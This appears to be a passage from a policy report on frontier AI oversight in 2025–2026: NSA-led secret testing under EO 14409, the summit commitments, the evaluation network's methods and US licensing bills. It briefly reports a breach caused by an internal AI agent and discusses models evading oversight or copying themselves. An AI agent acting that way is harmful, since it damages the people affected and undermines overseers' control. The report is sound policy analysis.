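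Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from the order, which requires rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and untrustworthy insiders for the period when the government has a model. The framework must also explain how to choose the trusted partners. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, which left even allied governments unsure whether they could qualify for early access.

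One decision that became public was to exclude open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from the programme. The White House told developers this in August. That month, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the administration wanted American open-source AI to become a leading choice around the world (Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026)).

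The exclusion makes commercial sense but is hard to defend on cybersecurity grounds. A company can withdraw a closed model or tighten its safeguards after release, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied, so testing before release is worth more for open models than for closed ones. American agencies can examine an open model after release, as Kyle wanted his institute to do, but attackers will also have access to it by then.

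At the end of August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted access to "all the models" and that there were many conversations with developers. He did not name a company or say whether anyone had supplied an unreleased model (Defense One, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026), so his remarks do not show that the programme was running. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that the framework was still secret on 13 October.

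A September executive order promoted the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). By late October, CAISI had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's page lists the same tasks as before, with "AI" changed to "SI". Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate.

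| Regime | Risks covered | Testing body | Legal force | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Biology, hacking, software development and weak safeguards, in the published test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US AISI, sometimes with AISI | Voluntary agreements with two companies | No duty to publish, but some detailed reports |
| United States, June 2025 to May 2026 | "Demonstrable" security risks, plus flaws and influence in foreign models | CAISI | Voluntary agreements, with five companies by May 2026 | Some reports, including two on DeepSeek |
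| United States, since June 2026 | Hacking under EO 14409; other security risks at CAISI | NSA with the Treasury and CISA; CAISI for unclassified work | Voluntary, with export controls in the background | Secret benchmarks, threshold and framework; limited reports from CAISI |
| Britain, since February 2025 | Weapons, hacking, crime and risks from the models themselves | AISI | Voluntary | Some reports, including one on the July 2026 incident |

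The United States has tested for security risks throughout, so the 2025 renaming changed the testing less than EO 14409 did. The order moved decisions about the most capable models from a standards agency to a spy agency, which, unlike the standards agency, does not normally publish its work.

### The NSA as standard-setter and judge

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. Without an outside check, nobody with the necessary expertise can catch a mistake. A badly designed benchmark could miss a dangerous model or burden a harmless one without anyone outside the government knowing.

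EO 14409 is not entirely clear about who judges individual models. Trump assigned "such a determination" to the NSA's director directly after a clause about the threshold, so the phrase could refer to the threshold alone. But he named nobody else to judge individual models, and Defense One interprets the order as making the director responsible for that decision.

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, wrote that companies can refuse to take part, but "You can't decline the label" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The NSA could in principle assess a released model and designate it without asking the developer. The label has no legal consequences under the order, but it could matter a great deal to a company worried about export controls.

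The Federation proposes putting a third party between the developer and the agencies. It suggests federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts. The centres would assess the models, and officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. The Federation compares this to FedRAMP, the government's approval process for cloud services. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because companies currently cannot tell what would qualify them.

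These centres do not depend on AI companies for money, so they have no stake in whether a model gets the label. They would probably be good at finding technical errors, but because they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, they would probably be less willing to tell the NSA that its whole approach was wrong. An assessor's work would also take up part of the review, which lasts 30 days at most.

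The NSA also wants to use the models, an interest this proposal does not address. It was already trying out a version of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One. In a 5 June directive, Trump told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.

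An agency that uses AI for hacking probably understands the danger better than a standards institute would. But when it finds that a model is exceptionally good at breaking into networks, it also has reason to want that model soon and to say little about what it found.

### Secrecy and voluntary participation

The White House has said little in defence of secrecy, though there are good reasons to keep at least the benchmarks secret. An official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily share unclassified material widely, but gave no reason.

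Developers can train models on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes the scores poor measures of ability. Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations, made this argument in October when it released DualChem, a test it developed with CAISSI that uses chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's policy work, said the questions had to be new to models (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)).

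Publishing a detailed description of what worked in a hacking test could also help attackers. If the threshold is public, a developer might be tempted to tune its model to score just below it.

None of this requires keeping everything secret. Scale withheld DualChem's 600 questions but published a good deal about the results. The roughly 30 frontier models it tested got about half of the answers right, and the best got about two thirds. Even when models recognised that a question could be dangerous, they usually answered it. The NSA could publish scores in the same way. There is even less reason to withhold the framework, because its rules on confidentiality and on choosing partners contain no test questions, and Trump did not order the agencies to classify them.

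The case for voluntary participation is partly practical. Trump could set up the programme in two months without Congress, and agencies can change a voluntary test as models improve. Companies also benefit, since government hackers may find flaws that their own staff missed. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, opposes compulsory vetting on political grounds, arguing that a president could demand concessions from a company that cannot earn money from a model until the White House approves it. Some of those concessions might concern what the model is allowed to say.

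That danger is real, but the events of June suggest voluntary testing doesn't remove it. The administration could already use export controls to hold up a model, with no published standard for doing so. A law with clear criteria and a right of appeal might leave a president less room for such demands than the present arrangement does.

The Congressional Research Service warns that voluntary programmes could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short. It adds that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would create a target for spies and criminals, a risk that would also exist under compulsory testing.

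*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is more hopeful. It argues that EO 14409 creates what a workable mandatory system would need, a government benchmark that can measure when a model has become dangerous, and that this is a better basis for oversight than Biden's order was. Measuring what a model can do is better than inferring it from training compute. But if Congress made the tests compulsory, a company that failed one would want to challenge the result in court, which would be hard while the benchmark and the threshold were classified.

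## International commitments and joint assessment

Governments have coordinated on frontier AI by making commitments about conduct, including a plan to agree on when a model's risks become severe, and by working together on the science of testing. The commitments lost most of their content in 2025, and a small group of governments restored only part of it in late 2026. The main group for joint testing kept all its members, including the United States, but took a new name and a narrower purpose.

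### What governments and companies promised in Seoul

The British hosts of the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, capped attendance at 100 people from 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, a review by the Washington think tank CSIS. The main result was an agreement that frontier AI could cause serious harm and that the signatories should study the risks together. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed it, as did the European Union.

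In Seoul six months later, ministers hoped to propose common thresholds for severe risks before the summit in France. In the text on the Australian Government's website, they name two abilities that could create such risks: giving meaningful help to non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance when an AI system deceives people or copies itself without permission. They do not list hacking, although Biden had included it in his definition of a dual-use model seven months before.

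The ministers promised only to attempt a draft, saying they "plan to collaborate" and had "the ambition of developing proposals". They said nothing about adopting it. China took part in the talks but is not among the signatories in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. In the same release, Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would set the thresholds at which risks become severe.

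Sixteen companies had agreed to their part the day before, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu AI. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each of them would:

1. set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them;
2. monitor how close each model came to a threshold;
3. explain how it would keep risks below the threshold;
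4. in the extreme case, not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks low enough.

Each company also had to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. The company was supposed to set its thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate, and to align those thresholds with any relevant international agreement its government had joined.

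The companies' promises therefore depended partly on the governments' work. If governments had agreed that step-by-step help with growing a dangerous virus was a severe risk, companies would have had a common starting point. Without an agreement, each company could decide for itself which risks were intolerable and how to measure them.

### What happened to the thresholds in Paris

The French summit of February 2025 was much larger, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. President Macron wanted to convey optimism about AI and attract investment, and he secured commitments of more than €109 billion, according to CSIS.

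Governments had a forum where they could have prepared the thresholds. For seven months before the summit, a working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups met to discuss AI governance. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by the group's Indian and French co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, describes the aim as a map of the whole field, from technical standards to ethics guidelines, including safety frameworks. Such a map may help governments new to the subject, but it does not establish when a model is too dangerous.

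The summit's statement has six priorities: access to AI, trustworthiness, innovation without market concentration, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation. The signatories backed a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on its effects on work. In a short paragraph on trust and safety, they praised the two earlier summits and wrote that they "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They set no thresholds and no new date for proposing any, and did not explain why the proposals from Seoul had not arrived. They also included no way for outsiders to verify whether signatories keep their promises.

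News reports and commentaries give different numbers of signatories. The copy on the Canadian Prime Minister's website lists 60: 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. CSIS counts 61, and Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations* counts 63. The counts probably date from different times, since Macron's office said that more countries might join in the hours after the event, according to Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill's Reuters report.

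A comparison of the Canadian list with the one from Seoul shows that, of the 27 countries that had planned to propose thresholds before Paris, 21 signed a statement that contained no thresholds. The other six were Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Britain and the United States.

Britain and the United States had different reasons for refusing to sign the Paris AI summit declaration. A British spokesperson said it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions about national security. The United States gave no immediate reason, but CSIS reports that the American government disliked the emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) bases its account of the American reasons on Vance's speech against excessive regulation.

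*The Paris AI Summit*, by Tasioulas, Cofone and Green of Oxford, disputes the British explanation, suggesting that Britain wanted to stay close to Washington and already preferred lighter regulation than the EU. That may well be true, but the official reason is also consistent with Britain's decision three days later to rename its institute to emphasise security. Neither government gave the missing thresholds as its reason, although Britain had co-hosted the summit that promised them.

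### Was Paris a failure?

People who had wanted a safety summit criticized it harshly. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with extreme risks, urged countries not to sign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the summits because this one had produced so little.

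Tasioulas and his co-authors also called Paris a missed opportunity, because the leading democracies could not agree on a common approach to regulation. But they welcomed the change of focus that the critics deplored. They thought Bletchley had concentrated too much on existential threats, and that the Paris statement rightly turned to human rights, sustainability, inclusion and the future of work.

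The wider agenda attracted China and many developing countries, whereas only ten countries and the EU had signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul. But governments also sign a statement more readily when it requires less of them. The critics have the better argument about the thresholds, because governments could have kept them while adding jobs and the environment. The Seoul ministers had already covered innovation and inclusivity alongside thresholds in one document.

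The sponsors of the common thresholds lost interest as the summit's theme changed, and the plan to draft them disappeared in Paris. The thresholds still do not count as a stranded proposal, because no government had presented a draft detailed enough for others to adopt.

The companies did better than the governments at following through on the Seoul plan. According to CSIS, many had published their safety frameworks by the time of the summit, although none presented them there and several used the event to launch products. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined the commitments by 7 February 2025. California's SB 53 later required large developers to publish and follow similar frameworks. However, companies still choose their own thresholds, a problem that the governments' half of the Seoul plan might have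 solved.

### From the G7 statement to Delhi

The G7 leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity at their June 2025 summit in Canada. They wanted to speed up adoption, meet AI's demand for energy and help small businesses "move from uncertainty to opportunity". According to Kraus, their main worries were strain on power grids and the danger that some people would miss out. Two years earlier, the G7's code of conduct had asked developers to test models for biological threats and the ability to copy themselves. The 2025 statement had no risk thresholds, no deadlines for reducing risks and no verification.

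NATO adopted a plan that month for its members to put new technologies into use within 24 months of identifying a need. According to the plan's published summary, members accept some risk as an inherent part of moving quickly.

By then several international initiatives had lost their American sponsor. Besides the G7 code, the talks with China and the work at the UN, Kraus mentions the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which the United States signed in autumn 2024 after seeking exemptions for private companies, and a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which American diplomats promoted in 2023 and 2024. In their action plan, Trump's officials criticised "vague" codes, probably with the G7 code in mind.

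Other countries can still use the G7 code or join the treaty without the US government's support, and some governments were citing the G7 process behind the code as late as November 2026. But without that support, it is much harder to get American developers to change what they do.

The summit series continued in February 2026 with India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The United States and China both endorsed the declaration, which relied on voluntary initiatives and contained no risk thresholds, deadlines or verification. Companies promised to share anonymised data about how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Both promises are worthwhile, but unlike the Seoul commitments, neither could require a company to hold back a model.

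### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, Macron hosted another meeting on AI in Paris, this time mainly about safety. Around 50 people took part, many by video. They included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the resulting declaration.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies that signed on the day, and it remained open to other signatories. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted a day later, lists nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but only nine companies, omitting the Japanese firm Sakana AI.

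The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, particularly hacking, weapons and loss of control. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to set up a public repository. American testing, by contrast, has been secretive since June.

On responsibility, developers promised to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This addresses incidents like the Medicare breach, which was caused by an internal OpenAI agent. Developers also promised to support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", a condition that makes it easy to refuse. Governments recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. France was among them, although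 it had questioned the EU's AI Liability Directive two years earlier.

The strongest sentence in the declaration commits signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, so its effect depends on whether a country has such standards. Britain had signed by 10 November, and on 18 November its MPs confirmed that it had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

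The commitments on incidents are weaker. Signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information on serious hacking and control incidents, and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. Even if the declaration had been in force in June, OpenAI would have had no deadline for telling Australia about the Medicare breach.

The French advocacy group CeSIA said that the Paris Call lacked teeth and had no shared risk limits. That description is fair, since the call contains no thresholds or deadlines. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) mention verification only as a single word in a list of urgent priorities. The Canadian text omits the word, and no version explains who would verify what.

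Still, the governments in Paris had returned to the problem that ministers had taken on in Seoul. Their account of the work that led to the Call mentions the Seoul commitments, the G7's code process and a UN Security Council meeting in September, but not the Delhi summit or Macron's own 2025 summit.

### A global framework within a year

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, supported by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). In an earlier speech, published on the UN website, he put more emphasis on inequality and warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots".

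Guterres's proposal sets a deadline but leaves governments to negotiate the thresholds. Independent oversight could provide verification. As secretary-general, he can call for a framework but cannot bind any state to it. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to pursue the plan for most of the year. Four days before Guterres spoke, Trump told foreign leaders that the United States opposed robust regulation.

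China may be more willing to support a framework under the UN. It has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and published an action plan on global AI governance. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, also puts the UN at the centre. It argues that national rules cannot contain AI's risks because those risks cross borders. It also condemns export controls on technology as zero-sum thinking. That criticism makes the plan look less neutral in Washington, and a framework would achieve little without the United States, which has most of the leading AI developers.

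| Commitment | Thresholds | Deadline | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, governments (May 2024) | Planned, never agreed | Proposals before the Paris summit | None |
| Seoul, companies (May 2024) | Each company sets its own | Frameworks by the Paris summit | Public reporting; outside testing as appropriate |
| Paris statement (February 2025) | None | None | None |
| G7 statement (June 2025) | None | None for reducing risks | None |
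| Delhi declaration (February 2026) | None | None | None |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | None | None | A stated priority in some versions; independent testing "where appropriate" |
| Guterres's proposal (November 2026) | Left to negotiation | One year | Independent oversight |

### How the Network turned to measurement

The testing institutes had begun to cooperate before governments changed their priorities in 2025. In November 2024 the United States convened the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which also included testing bodies from Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union. In joint tests, several members put the same models through the same tasks in different languages. In July 2025 they extended these tests to AI agents, looking at leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking.

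In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name dropped the word "safety", which two of the main institutes had already removed from their own names. No member left the group. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

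Members justified the work in different ways. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said the Network's mission was to build trust, which his government considers vital for getting people to use AI. The American agency NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST also credits CAISI with founding the Network in November 2024, seven months before CAISI took that name.

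This flexibility probably helped the Network survive. Agreeing on how to run a test requires much less of Washington than agreeing on thresholds, which would have meant accepting a foreign view of when an American model was too risky. An agreement on testing can also serve a government that mainly wants its own standards to become the international ones. NIST notes that the members' preliminary consensus reflected much of CAISI's existing work.

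### What the Network agreed on

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of consensus, including that evaluators should have a clear objective, report their methods so that others can repeat the test, state how uncertain their results are and check for errors. They should also test in different languages, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in others. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists five questions that members had not settled. One is whether tests should use a risk model, a theory of how the ability being measured could lead to real harm.

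The Network's first guide to best practice followed in July. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside evaluators who use existing tests and let a computer program, often another AI model, grade the answers. Someone who wants to know how well a model answers graduate-level science questions would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Define the ability precisely, and state what the test leaves out.
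2. Survey the public benchmarks. Avoid those on which all the best models already score highly, and those whose questions may have been in the training data.
3. Grade every model by the same criteria. The prompts may differ between models if the aim is to find out what each can do at its best.
4. Try to bring out the model's full ability, for example by rewording prompts that it refuses to answer, and record every change.
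5. Compare a sample of the automatic grades with human judgements.
6. Keep logs, and look through them for faults in the test itself.

The fourth step, which evaluators call capability elicitation, can greatly change a result. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 questions and answers 50 of the other 70 correctly. It scores 50%, but it got 71% of the questions it attempted right. If better prompts removed the refusals and the model did equally well on the 30 it had refused, its score would rise to 71% with no change in the model. Two institutes that handled refusals differently could disagree about whether a model was dangerous without knowing why.

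The guide is useful for that reason, but it does not explain how to build a test or interpret the results. It also leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, tests of what a model tends to do (propensity evaluations) and studies of how much a model helps a person with a task (uplift studies).

Those are most of the tests that the Seoul thresholds would have needed. An uplift study is the most direct way to find out whether a model meaningfully helps someone trying to make a biological weapon, and the ministers in Seoul had mentioned a model's "propensity to evade human oversight". The Network says it may cover these areas later. It reasonably started with automated tests, which are easier, because new evaluators will probably run those first.

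Members have begun to fill some of the gaps. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes papers from three national institutes, published around a meeting in Seoul in July. Singapore's paper covers testing a whole AI system, including the tools and software around the model. Canada's paper recommends as much openness as possible, except for dangerous material such as test data on weapons or hacking. France's paper advises evaluators with little money to decide first whose decision a test will inform and which results would change it. The members plan to address the abilities of AI agents next, which seems overdue after that summer's incidents.

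### The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

The summits also produced a scientific report that did not depend on the Network or on common rules. After Bletchley, governments asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead a review of the evidence on advanced AI. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit, and the first full International AI Safety Report, which had more than 100 contributors, came out a week before the Paris summit. The leaders in Paris largely ignored it, although Bengio spoke at many of the side events. A second edition appeared in February 2026, shortly before the Delhi summit, and this time the United States did not back it.

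The UN set up a body with a similar purpose. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, its members agreed to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the countries that signed the Paris statement reaffirmed that commitment. The General Assembly settled the terms of both in August 2025 and appointed the panel's 40 members the following February, over American opposition. The panel summarises evidence each year but does not recommend particular policies. Governments can discuss policies at the dialogue, which has meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

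Joint assessment depended less on American support than international commitments did. Scientists can review the evidence on American models without the US government's approval, as long as companies and researchers publish enough of it. But a shared report cannot replace access to unreleased models, which companies still grant mainly to the British and American institutes.

### Methods without thresholds

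There is a good case for working on methods first. In 2024 nobody knew how to measure most of the relevant dangers reliably, and the Seoul ministers wanted more data. Thresholds set in early 2025 might also have covered the wrong dangers, since the ministers' examples did not include hacking, which did the most to change American policy a year later. Kraus also argues for patience on the more general ground that rules assuming a single round of testing before release could become outdated if models keep learning while people use them.

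However, governments could have developed methods and thresholds together, as they had planned. A deadline might have forced them to settle basic questions such as whether a test needs a risk model, which the Network was still discussing a year after Paris. Governments can also revise a rough threshold, and agreeing on one gives them practice in deciding together how to respond to a bad result.

They gave up that last step. Suppose that institutes in Britain and Japan test the same model by the same method and find that it gives amateurs substantial help with a biological weapon. The Network's work lets them be more confident that their results are comparable, but it does not establish that the result is severe or oblige the developer to respond. The French institute's advice to decide in advance what a test result would change is sound, but only someone with authority over the developer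 can follow it fully.

Evaluation methods can become binding when a government attaches them to a rule. The Network's guide notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. The past two years of work on methods would therefore be useful if countries returned to the thresholds, which they could do through the common framework in the Paris Call.

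Individual governments and companies set their own thresholds. Trump told the NSA to define one for models' hacking ability, and the result is classified, so an allied institute can follow all of the Network's guidance and still not know whether the United States would consider a model it has tested dangerous.

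## Licensing and other binding oversight

Thresholds and test results have little effect unless someone has the authority to act on them. In December 2026 the US government had no statute designed to let it hold back a dangerous AI model, although in June it had used export controls to force two models off the market. The European Union had such a statute and was reportedly preparing to use it against two American developers.

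### From voluntary review to licensing

Licensing makes an activity illegal until the state permits it. A developer would have to show an agency that its model met certain conditions and wait for approval before training or releasing it. If the agency only has the power to block a model, the developer can go ahead unless the agency intervenes. Mandatory testing is weaker than either, since the law requires tests but lets the developer release the model whatever the result. A reporting duty only requires the developer to hand over information, and under voluntary review it can decline to take part.

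Suppose a test shows that a new model can break into the control systems of power plants:

| Rule | Can the developer opt out? | Who decides after the bad result? | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review, as in EO 14409 | Yes | The developer | The release goes ahead |
| Reporting, as in California's SB 53 | No | The developer | The release goes ahead |
| Mandatory testing | No | The developer | The release goes ahead |
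| Power to block | No | The agency, if it acts | The release goes ahead |
| Licensing | No | The agency | The release stays illegal |

The last column matters most when an agency is short of staff. Licensing then delays every model, including harmless ones, whereas dangerous models get through if the agency only has a power to block them.

When Trump signed EO 14409, Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman who co-chairs the bipartisan AI caucus, repeated a common criticism of voluntary review, that companies could still release powerful models without "meaningful evaluation or review", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. He also criticised the lack of guidance on what would happen if the government found a threat.

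The leading developers disagreed that month about how much further to go. OpenAI proposed an evaluator that could not block a release. Eight days later Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that the tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Quartz (2026) adds that fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

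Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks for a government power to "block or deter" the release of any model with a serious chance of causing a catastrophe. That wording is broad enough to include a fine after release, which might deter a company but would not stop a model already in use.

### Licensing in the Senate, 2023 to 2025

The American licensing idea reached its widest audience on 16 May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke their licences. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, preferred to regulate particular uses of AI. Four months later, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, included licensing in their joint framework.

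The Blumenthal-Hawley framework would have required a licence for companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. It would also have let an independent oversight body audit licence holders and let people harmed by AI sue. But the framework was a short outline that did not specify how capable a model had to be before it needed a licence, or how long the oversight body could take to decide.

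By 2025 licensing had almost no support in the executive branch, and Altman had changed his position. In May he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. Trump's July action plan contained no licensing scheme.

Blumenthal and Hawley tried again in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the largest models to take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department. A developer that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. In the July essay *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) describes most federal AI proposals as inoffensive and names this bill as one of the few exceptions.

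Licensing therefore does not fit the definition of a stranded proposal. Its sponsors still supported it after the framing changed, but they were two senators who had never had the votes to pass it, and no president had adopted it. The turn to innovation in 2025 weakened its position further.

### Attempts to override state laws

While licensing stalled, Congress spent much of its time on AI debating whether federal law should override state AI laws, which is known as preemption. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Bullock objects that the moratorium would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing".

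In an executive order in December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws that conflicted with his policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so he still needed Congress to pass the federal one.

The National Policy Framework for AI followed in March 2026. It recommended that the government make plans, in consultation with industry, "to mitigate potential concerns" about the security of advanced models, according to the Congressional Research Service, but this recommendation would not impose a duty on developers.

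States kept legislating, and Illinois has joined California and New York in passing a law on frontier models. The Illinois law also requires outside audits, although the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Bullock expects auditors in such a system to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. State governments also have much less capacity than the federal government to supervise technical audits of companies based elsewhere.

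### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to support preempting state AI laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed to a deal, citing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. They released a 269-page draft on 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed EO 14409. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

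It was a discussion draft, which the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes as a way to collect comments before formal introduction. Bullock calls it the best federal framework for frontier AI that anyone has put forward. Its main provisions on severe risks would work as follows:

1. Large developers publish and follow a safety framework, describe each new model's abilities and test results, and report critical safety incidents. Some of this text comes almost word for word from California's SB 53.
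2. The Commerce Department can set minimum standards for those documents by regulation.
3. Independent auditors regularly assess whether a developer's safeguards are adequate.
4. CAISI, the federal testing centre, moves out of NIST, receives $100 million a year and licenses the auditors.

The second provision addresses a weakness of SB 53, the California law. Elon Musk's company xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a brief and general framework, and the state has no realistic way to make the company add detail. Under the provision, the Commerce Department could require more detail.

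The draft would license auditors but not models. Developers that broke the rules would face fines and court injunctions, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). But Bullock finds it unclear what happens if a developer hires an auditor, opens its records and then ignores the auditor's conclusion that its safeguards are poor. CAISI could punish a refusal to cooperate, but it might not be able to make the developer fix anything. The whistleblower protection has a similar gap, because it covers employees who report a violation of federal law but not those who report a serious but legal danger.

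In exchange, the bill would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Some commentators think this covers only the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, in which case the bill would replace three state schemes with a stronger federal one. Bullock doubts that courts would agree. In 2012, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on certain meat sales because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same logic, a court might strike down a state law on children's chatbots if a company could comply only by training its model differently.

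He concludes that Congress should not pass the draft as written. His main concern is that it would stop states from passing laws between 2027 and 2029, when the risks may be greater and legislation may be politically easier to pass. If Congress then failed to act again, the country could be left with the rules of 2026.

Many safety groups were less willing to negotiate. Leicht writes in *The Flood* that Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan that left out the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to school shootings. He liked the draft and worries that politicians who consider an unpopular compromise on AI safety will now expect the same treatment, though he grants that the bill would probably have failed anyway. According to Quartz, Anthropic supported leaving state laws in place unless Congress passes something at least as strict as the company's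 own proposal.

The groups' strategy relies on the terms improving with time. Public concern, the summer's incidents and the developers' warnings increased the pressure on Congress after June, which supports that strategy. But Congress had still passed nothing by December, and Trahan's draft with a narrower preemption clause would be better than holding out for a bill that never becomes law.

Several other bills compete with the draft. The FRONTIER Act had a House bill number, H.R. 9925, by late July, and *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) suggests it could become the country's first comprehensive framework for frontier AI. The AI Civil Rights Act would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service. In October, Trump's adviser David Sacks complained about another bill circulating in Congress, which he said Anthropic had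 written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that it would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

### How the government suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 10 June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the government to be able to block dangerous models. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to block access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company turned both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department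 sent the order.

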